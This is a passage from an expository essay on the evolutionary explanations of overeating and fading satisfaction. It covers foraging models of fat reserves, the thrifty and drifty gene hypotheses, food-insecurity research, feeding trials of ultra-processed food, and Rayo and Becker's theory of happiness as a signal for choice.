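Higginson, McNamara and Houston (2016), in *Fatness and fitness*, simulated an animal with an unreliable food supply. At each step the animal burns some energy and either rests or forages. Resting is safe but brings no food, while foraging carries a 40% chance of finding food, in items of varying size, and a small chance of meeting a predator. The animal starves if its reserves reach zero. Fat makes it less agile, so a predator is three times as likely to kill an animal with full reserves as one with none. A heavier animal also burns more energy.

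The researchers then computed which choice, at each level of reserves, would keep the long-run death rate as low as possible. In their default case, the best policy had a single threshold, which was to forage at 19 units or fewer and rest above that. Survival fell much faster when they lowered the threshold than when they raised it.

This imbalance follows from how bad luck accumulates; they had not built it in directly. Reserves determine how many failures in a row an animal can survive, and long runs of failure are much rarer than short ones. With a 40% chance of success, the chance of five failures in a row is about 8%, of ten 0.6%, and of twenty less than 1 in 25,000. The risk of starvation therefore rises steeply as reserves fall, while each extra unit of fat adds roughly the same small risk of predation.

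A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows the two risks together. Suppose each unit of reserves lasts for one failed attempt, and the risk from predators over the same period rises steadily from 6 in 1,000 with no reserves to 18 in 1,000 with 50 units.

| Units of reserves | Starvation, deaths per 1,000 | Predation, deaths per 1,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.8 | 7.2 | 85.0 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 14.4 |
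| 15 | 0.5 | 9.6 | 10.1 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| 25 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

The best level of fat is 15 units. Carrying 10 units fewer multiplies the death rate by more than eight, while carrying 10 more raises it by about a fifth. The best level is always where one more unit of fat adds as much risk from predators as it removes from starvation. Because the risk from predators rises so gently, that balance occurs only where the starvation curve has almost flattened out, and beyond that point neither risk changes much.

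Higginson and colleagues found the imbalance with every set of values they tried, including versions with long famines and versions in which predation rose steeply with weight. The size of the imbalance still depends on the animal's biology. Extra weight might harm a small bird in flight far more than a large animal on the ground, and if so, the imbalance should be smaller in the bird.

When moving between the refuge and the feeding ground is itself dangerous, the best strategy is to start foraging when energy reserves fall to a lower threshold and stop when they reach a higher one. The animal then feeds and rests in long bouts instead of switching back and forth. Eating well past the starting level is not overshooting, because it reduces the number of dangerous trips.

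### A weak penalty is not a reason to overeat

In the model, an animal does best if it stops eating at 19 units, and one that stops at 25 is more likely to die. Selection therefore acts against eating too much as well as too little, but it acts only weakly against eating too much.

Weak selection allows other factors to cause the excess, and Higginson and colleagues suggest two. Mutations that weaken the limits on eating may persist because they do little harm, an idea close to the drifty gene hypothesis, which belongs to the second view. Very rewarding food may also override limits that were never strong.

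The drive-reduction example can illustrate the second possibility. As before, an animal with a deficit of 10 units eats in bites of 2, its drive is the square of the deficit, and the fifth bite brings it to its setpoint. Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that a surplus counts a tenth as much as a deficit, so that a surplus of 2 gives a drive of 0.4 instead of 4, and that the taste of the food adds 3 points to every bite.

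| Bite | Surplus afterwards | Reward with equal penalties and taste | Reward with one-tenth penalty, no taste | Reward with one-tenth penalty and taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | −1.0 | −0.4 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 4 | −9.0 | −1.2 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 6 | −17.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 8 | −25.0 | −2.8 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 10 | −33.0 | −3.6 | −0.6 |

When the penalties for eating too little and too much are equal, the animal stops on time even if the food is tasty. It also stops on time when the penalty for overeating is weak but the food is plain, because a small penalty is enough when taste doesn't tempt it to continue. It overeats only when the penalty is weak and the food is tasty, taking four bites too many. So if people overeat when food is cheap and delicious, a weak urge to stop could be part of the cause, even though the same urge was enough when they ate plain foods like tubers.

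Error management theory describes one way in which the greater danger of running short does favour carrying more. An animal can't control its reserves exactly. Suppose the animal in the first table ends up 4 units above or below its target, with equal chance. If it aims at the ideal of 15, deaths average 11.4 per 1,000, because the risk of death at 11 units is so high. If it aims at 18, they average 10.7. Selection would then favour a target of 18, so the animal would carry 3 units more than the ideal on average, although it would still fall slightly short half the time. But the margin is a fixed amount that suits the size of the animal's errors, so the animal still stops and resists going higher.

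The model also doesn't explain why some people stay heavier than others for years. Its animals all follow the same strategy and differ only in luck, so a fat one soon becomes average. Higginson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that individuals may have different setpoints suited to their own metabolism and circumstances.

### The thrifty gene hypothesis

The best-known version of the first view attributes such differences to genes. In 1962 the geneticist James Neel proposed that famines were common enough in human history to favour a "thrifty genotype". *Integrating the Thrifty Genotype and Evolutionary Mismatch Hypotheses* quotes his description of its carriers as "exceptionally efficient in the intake and/or utilization of food". They would have stored more fat when food was plentiful and survived or reproduced better when it ran out. In a modern city without famines, the same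 genes would lead to obesity and diabetes.

Neel was mainly trying to explain diabetes. *Has Human Evolution Stopped?* describes his proposed mechanism, in which the genes that predispose a person to diabetes would also make the body release insulin quickly after eating, so that less sugar is lost through the kidneys. Selection against such genes would be mild, because diabetes usually develops after people have had most of their children. Later surveys have found that, on modern diets, diabetes is more common in populations with a recent history of famine or scarce food. This fits Neel's explanation, but these populations also differ from others in ancestry, poverty and how suddenly their diets changed.

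The most damaging objection is that if thrift was so valuable, nearly everyone should have the genes for it, and nearly everyone with enough food should be obese. Nettle, Andrews and Bateson (2016) report in *Food insecurity as a driver of obesity in humans* that 33.7% of adults in the United States were obese in 2014, against 19.4% in Switzerland and 3.3% in Japan. Few people in any of these countries lack access to rich food. Even in the United States, about a third of adults are neither overweight nor obese. A defender can reply that the genes spread only partway, but must then explain why such useful genes did not spread further.

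Critics also argue that famine killed too few people in ways that body fat could have prevented. *The Microbiota and Evolution of Obesity* notes that infections and diarrhoea are major causes of death in famines, and body fat may not help much against either. It also cites Wang and Speakman, who looked for signs of past selection at 115 genetic variants linked to obesity and found none. This is evidence against the idea that thrifty variants explain why some people are fatter than others. It counts less against a general human tendency to store fat, because a gene that everyone shares wouldn't appear among variants that differ between people.

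The argument from famine deaths is weaker than it looks. In the first table above, starvation causes fewer than one death in twenty at the best level of reserves because the animal carries fat. If starvation were impossible, the best level would be zero. In all the realistic versions of their model, Higginson and colleagues also found that predators caused most deaths, while the risk of starving still strongly influenced the threshold. Hunger can also lower fertility long before it kills, and probably does so most in lean people.

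This reply supports the first view in general, but it doesn't solve Neel's problem of explaining why some people stay thin. And if the reply is right, the number of famine deaths can't show how strong the selection was, so defenders and critics both need other evidence.

### Fat as insurance

Nettle and colleagues propose a version that doesn't imply that everyone will be fat. In their insurance hypothesis, people inherit a rule for adjusting their fat reserves. A person needs little fat when food is reliably available but should carry more when access is uncertain, even if the average supply is the same.

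In the model, an animal with no reserves certainly starves, one with 1 unit starves half the time, and one with 2 or more is in no immediate danger of starving. Each unit of weight adds 1% to the chance of dying from something else. The animal finds food with a fixed probability in each period and decides how much to eat. If food is certain, it should eat only when its reserves drop to 2 units. If it finds food 80% of the time, it should start eating at 4 units, and if it finds food only 40% of the time, at 7.

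Birds often behave this way. Nettle and colleagues describe an experiment in which captive greenfinches received either unlimited food or the same total amount at unpredictable times of day, and ten of the eleven birds gained weight on the unpredictable schedule. This comes close to testing the insurance explanation against the decay explanation, and the result fits insurance. Low-ranking willow tits, which other birds can push away from food, carry more fat than high-ranking ones, and they lost weight when researchers removed the higher-ranking birds.

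In a later review, *Food insecurity as a cause of adiposity*, Bateson and Pepper (2023) report mixed results. Starlings usually gain weight when their food becomes unpredictable, but zebra finches don't. Starlings lost weight, however, when researchers cut their feeding time by 40%, perhaps because they could no longer eat enough to store any energy. The usual gain is about 3%, which shows that birds adjust their target weight but is far smaller than the gain in human obesity.

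#### The evidence in people

Nettle and colleagues combined 125 studies of food insecurity, which researchers measure by asking people whether they run out of food or worry that they will. Food-insecure people had 21% higher odds of high body weight. Adjusting for income and similar factors made little difference, but correcting for unpublished null results cut the estimate by about a third.

The average combines groups that differed in ways the hypothesis did not predict. The odds were about 50% higher among women in rich countries. The association was absent among men, small or absent among children, and close to zero overall in poorer countries.

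Nettle and colleagues offer an explanation for each gap. In poorer countries, the available food may not be rich enough for people to rebuild their reserves between shortages. In Trinidad and Tobago, people with insecure access to food were no heavier than others but were more likely to say they were trying to gain weight. For men, extra weight may have been more harmful in the past because they ranged further and fought more. In the model, an animal responds less to uncertainty if the harm rises more steeply with weight, but it also stays very lean at all times. Men's weight, however, has risen as steeply as women's, so something other than food insecurity must be making men heavier. Nettle and colleagues admit that it could be acting on women too.

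The pattern may not be fixed, either. *The Direct and Moderating Effect of Food Insecurity on Obesity*, a survey in an upper-middle-income country, linked severe food insecurity to obesity and found no significant difference between the sexes. Because it surveyed people only once, it can't show whether the food insecurity or the obesity came first.

Nobody has yet done the decisive experiment, which would make people's access to food uncertain and see whether they gained weight. Bateson and Pepper describe the closest trials so far, in which volunteers ate either six meals a day or a number that varied between three and nine. After two weeks of eating the same total amount of food, those on the irregular schedule burned less energy digesting their meals but had not gained significant weight. The volunteers knew their schedules in advance, so the trials tested the effect of irregular meals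 but not of uncertain access to food.

#### Gaining weight without eating more

The insurance hypothesis is less relevant to the urge to stop than it first appears, because gaining weight doesn't always require eating more. In four starling experiments that Bateson and Pepper review, birds with unpredictable food gained weight while eating about 13% less. They must have used less energy, and in one experiment they spent more time roosting. Surveys of women in rich countries likewise find that those with insecure access to food eat no more in total than others, although heavy people tend to under-report what they eat. But when volunteers in a laboratory could take what they liked from vending machines for three days, those with insecure access to food ate about 700 calories a day more than the others.

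These results may be compatible. An uncertain supply could make people eat more whenever they can, while shortages limit how much they eat overall and their bodies adapt by using less energy. *Food insecurity increases energetic efficiency, not food consumption* cites a study that followed children over time, in which girls who became food insecure gained weight without eating more, and boys kept their weight while eating less. Both sexes may therefore have become more energy efficient, but studies that measure only weight would miss this in boys. Weight gain alone is poor evidence of a weak urge to stop eating, because a body can build a larger reserve without any weakening of that urge.

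### When a diet resembles a famine

If uncertainty raises the target, a person might raise their own target by accident. Higginson and McNamara (2016), in *An adaptive response to uncertainty can lead to weight gain*, modelled an animal that can observe whether food is plentiful now but has to infer which of two worlds it lives in. In the good world, rich periods last 50 steps on average and poor ones 10. In the bad world, both last 20 on average. As each period goes by, the animal updates its estimate of which world it is in and adjusts how much it forages.

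The researchers then imposed "diets" by switching between poor and rich conditions every 32 steps. During each poor period, the animal lost weight and became more confident that it was in the bad world. When food returned, it built up more fat than an animal that had always had plenty. When its reserves ran low, it would accept up to twice as much risk of death for two items of food as an animal in constant plenty. On this account, a strong urge to eat after a diet is a sensible response to misleading evidence, because the brain cannot tell a voluntary diet from a shortage.

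The effect disappears if carrying fat doesn't raise the animal's energy use, or if conditions in the bad world change very slowly or very quickly. Faster diets, which switched every 8 steps, produced less gain in the short run. An animal that always had plenty of food eventually learned that the world was good and let its reserves fall back to normal. This suggests that abundant food alone can't explain obesity if this kind of learning controls weight.

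The model shows that dieting could cause weight gain, but it isn't based on measurements of dieters. The psychologist Michael Lowe has proposed the opposite explanation, that people prone to weight gain notice this and diet because of it, so dieting is a sign of future gain rather than its cause. Higginson and McNamara reply that the two explanations could both be true, with each diet adding to the problem that prompted it. Following dieters over time won't easily separate the two, because the people most likely to gain weight are also the most likely to diet. But the model, unlike Lowe's explanation, predicts that young mice that always have enough food should gain more weight from later shortages than mice that grow up with occasional shortages, because an interruption is more surprising when food has never run short before.

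## Second view: the limits on eating once worked and have since failed

On the second view, human ancestors limited their weight well enough for the lives they led. Either the genes behind those limits have since decayed, or the limits are intact but modern food overrides them.

### Two limits instead of one

The biologist John Speakman is the main defender of the view that the limits on eating once worked and have since failed. He and Joel Elmquist argue in *Obesity* (2022) that the body has dual intervention points, a lower and an upper limit between which it does not actively regulate its fat. They reject the idea that the body defends a single level of fat, as a thermostat holds a room at one temperature. On their model, someone with limits at 60 and 80 kilograms who goes from 68 to 68.5 over a holiday would feel no pressure to return. Americans typically gain 0.3 to 0.5 kilograms over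 the holidays and fail to lose it afterwards, which is hard to explain if the body strictly defends a single level.

As an animal gets fatter, its risk of starving falls and its risk of being killed by a predator rises. Over a wide middle range of fatness these changes nearly cancel, so selection might produce two limits. Speakman's own models suggest that selection would favour tight control around one level only if fat had an unrealistically strong effect on mortality.

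Speakman and Elmquist doubt that famine set the lower limit. They think illness is more likely, because sick people lose their appetite even when food is plentiful and survive on their fat. Women also need fat to reproduce. Speakman and Elmquist attribute the upper limit to predators. Animals that face more predators carry less fat, both in the wild and in laboratory experiments.

### How a limit could drift

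Three to four million years ago, human ancestors weighed about 25 to 35 kilograms, lived alone or in small groups, and shared their part of Africa with many large predators. By two million years ago, *Homo erectus* weighed 55 to 66 kilograms, lived in larger groups, and had weapons and fire. Many of the predators also died out. If being fat no longer made a person much more likely to be eaten, mutations that changed the upper limit would have done little harm and could accumulate by chance. Speakman calls this the drifty gene hypothesis, in contrast to Neel's thrifty gene hypothesis.

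Small random changes can add up to large differences between people. Suppose 100 genes affect the upper limit, and for each gene a person is equally likely to carry a version that raises the limit by 1 kilogram or one that lowers it by 1 kilogram. The average limit doesn't change, but about 18% of people have a limit at least 10 kilograms above the average, and about 3% have one at least 20 kilograms above. The genetics of body weight is broadly similar, with at least 900 known variants, most of which have small effects.

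Nobody would notice these differences while food was hard to get. Two neighbours with upper limits of 70 and 120 kilograms might both weigh 62. If rich food then became cheap, one would stop gaining at 70 and the other could keep gaining up to 120. Unlike the thrifty gene hypothesis, this view explains why many people stay lean when food is plentiful, since there is no reason to expect a random mutation to spread to nearly everyone.

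The hypothesis also fits the amount of fat some people carry. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, men store enough fat to live without food for about three weeks and women for about six. Some extremely obese patients have survived therapeutic fasts of up to 382 days. Speakman and Elmquist point out that no known disease or seasonal shortage requires a reserve that large, so an explanation of why people store some fat doesn't necessarily explain obesity.

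Their genetic evidence is less decisive. When selection spreads a useful variant quickly, the stretch of DNA around it spreads too, leaving a detectable pattern. The variant that lets adults digest milk shows this pattern clearly, but a typical obesity variant doesn't. Wang and Speakman found that signs of selection were no more common in the obesity genes they searched than in a random sample of other genes. *The Impact of Early Human Migration on Brown Adipose Tissue Evolution* cites nine signals of selection at variants linked to body mass, five of which favoured leanness.

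These results count against thrifty genes more than they support drift, because selection spread thinly over hundreds of variants might leave traces too faint for such searches to detect. If selection did favour leanness at some of these genes, the upper limit may have been less free to drift than the hypothesis requires.

The larger gap is that, according to *The dual hypothesis of homeostatic body weight regulation*, nobody knows how the body keeps weight below the upper limit. Speakman and Elmquist suspect that the signal is something other than leptin. For now, the hypothesis attributes obesity to the decay of a system that nobody has identified.

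### Would safety from predators move both limits?

Higginson and colleagues agree that starvation and predation push body fat in opposite directions, but they deny that each sets a separate limit. Because a lean animal can still be caught and a fat one can still starve after enough bad luck, both dangers affect where both limits should be.

Higginson and colleagues tested this in the version of their simulation that has two limits, which appear because switching between activities is itself dangerous. When they cut every predation risk to a hundredth, the lower limit rose along with the upper one. The animals became fatter on average, but the spread of their reserves stayed about the same, without the long tail of very fat individuals that the drifty gene hypothesis requires. Speakman's genetic model had seemed to reproduce the distribution of body mass in modern people, but the match disappeared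 when Higginson and colleagues let both limits drift.

They also object to the idea that the body is indifferent between the limits. An animal's reserves today affect its chance of starving next week, so it should always have some reason to gain or lose weight. In their simulation, an animal between the limits keeps gaining or losing, whichever it was already doing. A population of such animals might look indifferent, because some are gaining while others of the same weight are losing.

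Speakman and Elmquist reply briefly that the link between the limits seems to come from the simulation's assumptions, and that the two can certainly vary independently, as one of Speakman's models allows. This is only a partial answer, because selection could still favour raising both limits once the predators had gone, even if separate genes controlled them.

A stronger reply is that Higginson and colleagues calculated where the limits ought to be, whereas drift occurs when selection is too weak to keep them there. Their own finding that excess fat usually does little harm makes such weak selection plausible.

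The main remaining dispute is whether the lower limit rose too. Humans carry considerably more fat than other great apes, as their simulation would predict for a species that became safer. Speakman and Elmquist attribute the difference to infections, which spread more easily in large groups. However, drift explains the wide range of weights among people in the same town more easily than a simulation in which every animal follows the same strategy.

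### How food can defeat a working limit

Genetic drift over two million years can't explain why obesity became common within a few decades, because human genes have changed very little since the 1950s. Speakman and Elmquist accept this and attribute the obesity epidemic to old genetic differences interacting with a new environment. In the mismatch version, the new environment is the main cause, and the limits on eating may work as well as they ever did.

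Modern food may be more tempting than anything our appetite evolved to handle. Tinbergen found that herring gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food, peck even more at a thin red rod with white bands. Biologists call such an exaggerated trigger a supernormal stimulus. Pecking at red things works well as long as the only ones near the nest are bills. People find foods that get roughly equal energy from fat and carbohydrate, such as croissants, more rewarding than foods with the same calories mostly from one or the other. If wild foods seldom have that blend, it may act as a supernormal stimulus for people.

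Food can also weaken or delay the signals to stop eating without being more attractive. *Energy density*, the number of calories in a gram, matters because fullness depends partly on volume. Borer (2021), in *Why We Eat Too Much*, describes an 11-week study in which volunteers ate similar diets with either 20 to 25% or 30 to 35% fat. Both groups ate about 1,400 to 1,450 grams a day, so those on the fattier diet took in more calories, and the groups' weights diverged. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?* argues, however, that people do respond to the calories in energy-rich meals.

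*Eating speed* matters if some of the signals take time. If a signal takes 15 minutes to have any effect, someone eating 31 calories a minute will have eaten 465 by then, and someone eating 48 a minute will have eaten 720. Soft food may also spend too little time in the mouth to produce much of the early feedback that slows a meal. *Variety* also delays stopping, because each new flavour renews the appetite that the last one had reduced.

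*Protein* could affect how much people eat through "protein leverage", a mechanism the biologists Stephen Simpson and David Raubenheimer proposed in 2005. They suggested that people regulate protein more tightly than total energy, and keep eating until they have had enough of it. Someone who needs 300 calories of protein a day would eat 2,000 calories if protein made up 15% of the diet, but 2,400 if cheap starch and fat diluted it to 12.5%. On this account, the urge to stop is accurate but responds to protein rather than total energy, so people on the diluted diet eat surplus energy to get enough protein.

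### What the feeding trials found

Most trials of these ideas compare ultra-processed food with less processed food. The term "ultra-processed" comes from Nova, which classifies foods by how industrially processed they are. Its most processed group includes soft drinks and sweets, but also some wholegrain breads and fortified plant milks.

*Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known trial, in which 20 adults lived in a research hospital for four weeks. Each spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order, and could eat as much as they liked. The meals offered on the two diets had the same calories, sugar, fat, fibre and protein. People ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kilograms on that diet and lost 0.9 kilograms on the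 unprocessed one.

*Ultra-processed foods consumption and health-related outcomes* reports that the extra calories came from carbohydrate and fat, with no significant increase in protein. Protein leverage predicts this pattern, but the same pattern would appear if people ate more of the starchy and fatty items for some other reason.

The trial shows convincingly that the food changed how much people ate, but it can't show which property of the food was responsible. The diets matched in energy density only when drinks were counted, and the solid ultra-processed food was much more energy-dense. People also ate it faster, at 48 calories a minute compared with 31. Louie (2026), in *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, adds that the diets differed in palatability, although participants rated them as equally pleasant.

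#### Speed or choice?

Two of the competing explanations come from people who worked on the original trial. One of them, Ciarán Forde, thinks that texture and eating speed account for much of the result. Forde, Heuven and colleagues tested this in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* (2025) by comparing two diets that were both about 95% ultra-processed but differed in texture. Forty-one adults in the Netherlands spent two weeks on softer foods and two weeks on foods that take longer to chew, and the researchers told them the study was about protein and digestion. They ate 369 fewer calories a day on the slower diet, though they liked the two diets equally and reported almost the same hunger and fullness. Body weight didn't differ significantly between the diets, but people lost 0.43 kilograms of fat on the slower one.

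This is good evidence that food can delay stopping without tasting better, and that ultra-processed foods differ in their effect on intake. It is less clear that texture alone caused the difference. Protein supplied 19% of calories on the slower diet and 15% on the faster one. People ate 103 grams of protein a day on the faster diet. On the slower diet they would have reached that amount after about 2,150 calories, and they ate 2,301, so protein leverage could in principle explain the whole gap. Forde and colleagues report that differences in macronutrients did not account for it, but a trial in which both diets had the same share of protein would be more convincing.

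Another trial, *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake*, varied eating speed for 11 days and found that people did not eat more later to make up for eating less. If the body closely tracked its energy from day to day, they should have begun to compensate.

Hall is a co-author of the other explanation. In *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* (2025), Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues reanalysed 1,680 meals from the hospital trial, leaving out drinks and snacks. On the unprocessed diet, people ate 330 fewer calories a day from meals but 57% more food by weight, an increase seen in all 20 participants. They ate large helpings of vegetables and fruit and left pasta, steak and cream on the plate. Brunstrom and colleagues argue that if slow eating makes people stop after less food, the unprocessed meals should have been lighter.

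They propose that people choose food partly for its vitamins and minerals. In the unprocessed diet, foods with less than one calorie per gram supplied 42% of these micronutrients, so people had to fill up on bulky food to get them. In the ultra-processed diet, such foods supplied 5%, because manufacturers had fortified foods that were also rich in calories. French toast sticks and pancakes were among its best sources of vitamin A. Someone eating them could get calories and micronutrients from the same food and had no reason to leave room for low-calorie foods such as spinach.

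A statistical model with two main predictors, the share of a meal's energy from low-calorie foods and its balance of fat and carbohydrate, accounted for 88% of the difference in calories between the diets. That figure is less impressive than it sounds because the first predictor partly describes the result. A meal that gets much of its energy from spinach and berries will usually be low in calories, whatever the reason people chose them. Brunstrom and colleagues also acknowledge that their data provide no direct evidence of how people could detect micronutrients. Eating for variety, or a habit of finishing one's vegetables, might produce the same meals.

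#### Trials outside the hospital

Samuel Dicken and colleagues ran a longer trial in England, reported in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight* (2025). Fifty-five overweight or obese adults ate a minimally processed diet and an ultra-processed one for eight weeks each, with the food delivered to their homes. Both diets followed British nutritional guidelines, and participants could eat as much as they wanted. They lost 2.06% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one. SciTechDaily's *Eat More, Weigh Less* (2025) gives the estimated deficits as 290 and 120 calories a day, a gap of 170.

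The smaller gap, and the weight loss on both diets, suggest that ultra-processed food doesn't always lead to weight gain. Louie objects to commentators who described the smaller loss as "excess consumption", since participants didn't gain weight on average. He also notes that no one dropped out while on the ultra-processed diet, whereas 18% dropped out while on the other. The other diet may do little for people outside a trial if they stop following it.

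The remaining trials are harder to interpret:

- In Japan, nine men ate 813.5 calories a day more during a week of ultra-processed food, but they also ate about 15 grams a day less fibre.
- In a Copenhagen trial of 43 young men, the ultra-processed diet had twice as much saturated fat per calorie and about a quarter of the fibre. *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* reports no significant difference in calories eaten. Weight fell on the unprocessed diet and did not change significantly on the other, though the researchers had no objective check on what the men ate at home.
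- In an American trial that Down To Earth's *Eating less ultraprocessed food supports healthier ageing, new research shows* describes, people over 65 ate fewer calories on two diets low in ultra-processed food. The comparison was with their usual diets, which differed in many other ways.

Dolan (2026), in *Even when calories and nutrients match, ultraprocessed foods trigger a larger insulin*, reports a trial in which one ultra-processed meal raised insulin more than a whole-food meal with nearly the same nutrients. Processing may therefore have its own effects, but because the meals were a fixed size, the trial doesn't show that people would have eaten more of the ultra-processed food.

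Hall's former institute has run a trial that could settle part of the dispute. It enrolled 66 people and finished in August 2025, according to BiotechHunter's *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism*. The trial compared an unprocessed diet with three ultra-processed ones. The first ultra-processed diet was high in both energy density and very palatable foods, the second was high only in energy density, and the third was low in both. If energy density is the main cause, people should eat far less on the third than on the second.

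### Where decay and mismatch make different predictions

Hall's unprocessed diet came close to the test suggested earlier, giving people unlimited amounts of older kinds of food. Participants were offered twice the calories they needed and still lost weight on average. We would expect this if the urge to stop still works on plainer food, but it doesn't rule out decay. The body doesn't actively defend a weight between the two intervention points, so a change of food could lower it even if the upper limit had drifted far above where it once was.

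Overfeeding people on plain food would better distinguish the two explanations. If the upper limit has decayed, people should differ widely in how fat they get before their bodies resist further gain, whatever they eat. If the limit is intact but modern food bypasses it, then on plain food nearly everyone's body should start resisting further gain at a moderate level of fat, even in people who become obese on their usual diet.

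The versions also differ in their predictions for people who have already gained weight. Decay predicts that they will eventually reach their own upper limits and stop gaining, after which even more tempting food will add little weight. Mismatch predicts no such limit, and it implies that making food slower to eat or less dense should reduce intake in most people, lean or heavy. It can explain why some people stay thin only if people differ in how strongly food affects them, which they may well do. In the Dutch trial, 37 of the 41 participants ate less on the slower diet, by 80 to 773 calories a day, although some of that variation must be due to chance.

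Researchers could test the two explanations in other species, without relying on human history. If decay is the main cause, wild animals that still live among predators should have working upper limits and stay fairly lean when researchers give them unlimited soft, energy-rich food. If mismatch is the main cause, they should get fat. Laboratory mice would be a poor choice because their ancestors have lived without predators for many generations.

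## Third view: satisfaction fades because it guides choice and learning

The first two views are mainly about food and body fat, and neither explains why someone delighted by a pay rise in January is indifferent to it by June. On the third view, satisfaction fades because it is a signal, and a signal that never changes carries no information. Economists reached this idea by asking how a limited range of feeling could best help an animal choose between actions, while neuroscientists and computer scientists reached it by asking how an animal learns from rewards.

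### Happiness as a measuring instrument

The economists Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as a tool for ranking actions. Their 2005 draft uses the example of a hunter-gatherer looking for fruit. Genes can't specify which tree to climb, because that depends on local details only the forager can see. But genes can make finding fruit feel good, and foragers can then choose the action they expect to bring the most happiness on average.

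Selection rewards having children, but Robson and Robalino (2025) point out in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* that a person has too few children to learn much about which way of life produces more. Suppose one way of life produces two children with a probability of two-thirds and one child otherwise, while another produces two with a probability of only one-third. Someone who tried each once, kept whichever produced more children and tossed a coin after a tie would settle on the worse way of life a third of the time. An inherited taste for things that helped many generations of ancestors avoids this problem.

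Rayo and Becker assume two limits on happiness. First, it has a maximum and a minimum, because a brain can produce only so much feeling. Second, people can't tell which of two actions is better if the average happiness they expect from each is nearly the same. Both assumptions are plausible. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, cite evidence that neurons in the brain's pleasure centres respond more as electrical stimulation gets stronger, but only up to a point. Rayo and Becker mention an experiment in which people judged which of two weights was heavier, and did little better than chance when the weights were nearly equal.

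How happiness is spread over the possible results matters only because happiness has a maximum and people cannot detect very small differences in it. Without a maximum, every extra piece of fruit could feel so much better than the last that people would always notice the difference. If people could detect any difference, however small, then any kind of happiness that rose with the amount of fruit would rank the actions correctly.

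#### Two hillsides

Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 1. One hillside yields an average of 10 units of fruit a day and another yields 9, both with a standard deviation of 2. If happiness rises evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 100 units, average happiness differs by only 0.01 between the hillsides, which a forager might not notice. Now suppose happiness is 0 below 9.5 units and 1 above. The better hillside yields more than 9.5 units on about 60% of days and the worse one on about 40%, so average happiness differs by about 0.20.

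| Position of the step | Average happiness, better hillside | Average happiness, worse hillside | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 7.5 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| 9.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 11.5 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 13.5 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

No gradual slope can separate the hillsides by more than the best step does. A slope is equivalent to many small steps in different places, so its separation is the average of what those steps would achieve. For example, happiness that rises evenly between 5 and 14 units separates the hillsides by 0.11.

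Rayo and Becker's proof reaches the same conclusion from the formula for the difference in average happiness:

difference = ∫ V(y) × [f(y | better action) − f(y | worse action)] dy

Here V(y) is the happiness that y units of fruit bring, and each f gives the likelihood of that amount under one of the actions. The difference is largest when V is at its maximum wherever the better action makes y more likely, and at its minimum everywhere else. In the example, the two likelihood curves cross only once, at 9.5, so V has a single step there.

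A forager who can detect finer differences confuses the best hillside only with others almost as good. The ideal step then moves up towards 10, the average result of the best action. So the most useful dividing line between happiness and unhappiness is roughly what a person can expect to achieve by choosing well.

Real people feel degrees of happiness between bliss and misery, and the theory allows for this. If extreme feelings harm the body, the ideal happiness function becomes an S-shaped curve that is steepest at the reference point. In one of Rayo and Becker's versions, results 1, 8 and 27 units above the reference point raise happiness by 1, 2 and 3. Netzer (2009) uses a more general model in *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk* and finds that happiness should rise most steeply where an animal often has to choose and where mistakes do the most harm.

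### Why standards move

If the hillsides start to yield 50 and 49 units, the old step at 9.5 becomes useless, because the forager passes it every day on either one. Moving the step to 49.5 restores the difference of 0.20. If the yields fall to 5 and 4 instead, the forager is almost always disappointed on both hillsides, and the old step separates them by less than 0.01, so the standard has to move down as well as up.

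To put the step in the right place, the brain needs to predict what the forager can achieve. Past results help if good and bad conditions tend to last. In Rayo and Becker's simplest case, conditions persist but drift at random, and the best reference point is the previous result. A forager whose harvest rises from 10 to 50 is elated the first time and neutral when it harvests 50 again. In other cases the best prediction draws on several past results, so habituation takes longer.

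If the reference point already includes everything that predicts the harvest, only luck can make the result better or worse than expected, so richer foragers are no happier on average. *Evolutionary Efficiency and Mean Reversion in Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2004) presents an earlier version of the theory, in which happiness depends entirely on whether the surprise is good or bad.

Comparison with other people follows from the same reasoning. Suppose a forager brings home 8 units. That suggests good choices in a drought, when the neighbours average 6, but bad ones in a rich year, when they average 12. Subtracting the neighbours' average removes the effect of the weather, much as a firm may judge salespeople against each other because demand rises and falls for all of them.

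When conditions persist and also affect everyone, the best reference point combines both kinds of information:

reference point = own previous result + (neighbours' result now − neighbours' previous result)

Suppose everyone has been harvesting 50 units, and then the neighbours' harvest rises to 60 and stays there. In the first year, the forager's reference point is 50 + (60 − 50) = 60, so a harvest of 50 feels like a failure. In the second year, it is 50 + (60 − 60) = 50, so the same harvest no longer causes envy. The model therefore predicts that a neighbour who has always been richer will bother people less than one who has recently overtaken them.

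#### A simpler way to adjust

The brain may not need to make such predictions. *Adaptive utility* (Robson, Whitehead and Robalino, 2023) shows that a simple rule can adjust happiness to whatever rewards an animal encounters. Robson and Robalino explain the rule with an animal that can tell only which of several bands a reward falls into. If nine marks divide the rewards into ten bands, the best arrangement makes a reward equally likely to fall into each band. The animal then confuses two random rewards only when they fall into the same band, and it chooses the worse one 5% of the time. Under the rule, whenever a reward lands in a band, the marks on either side move slightly inwards, so the bands become narrow where rewards are common.

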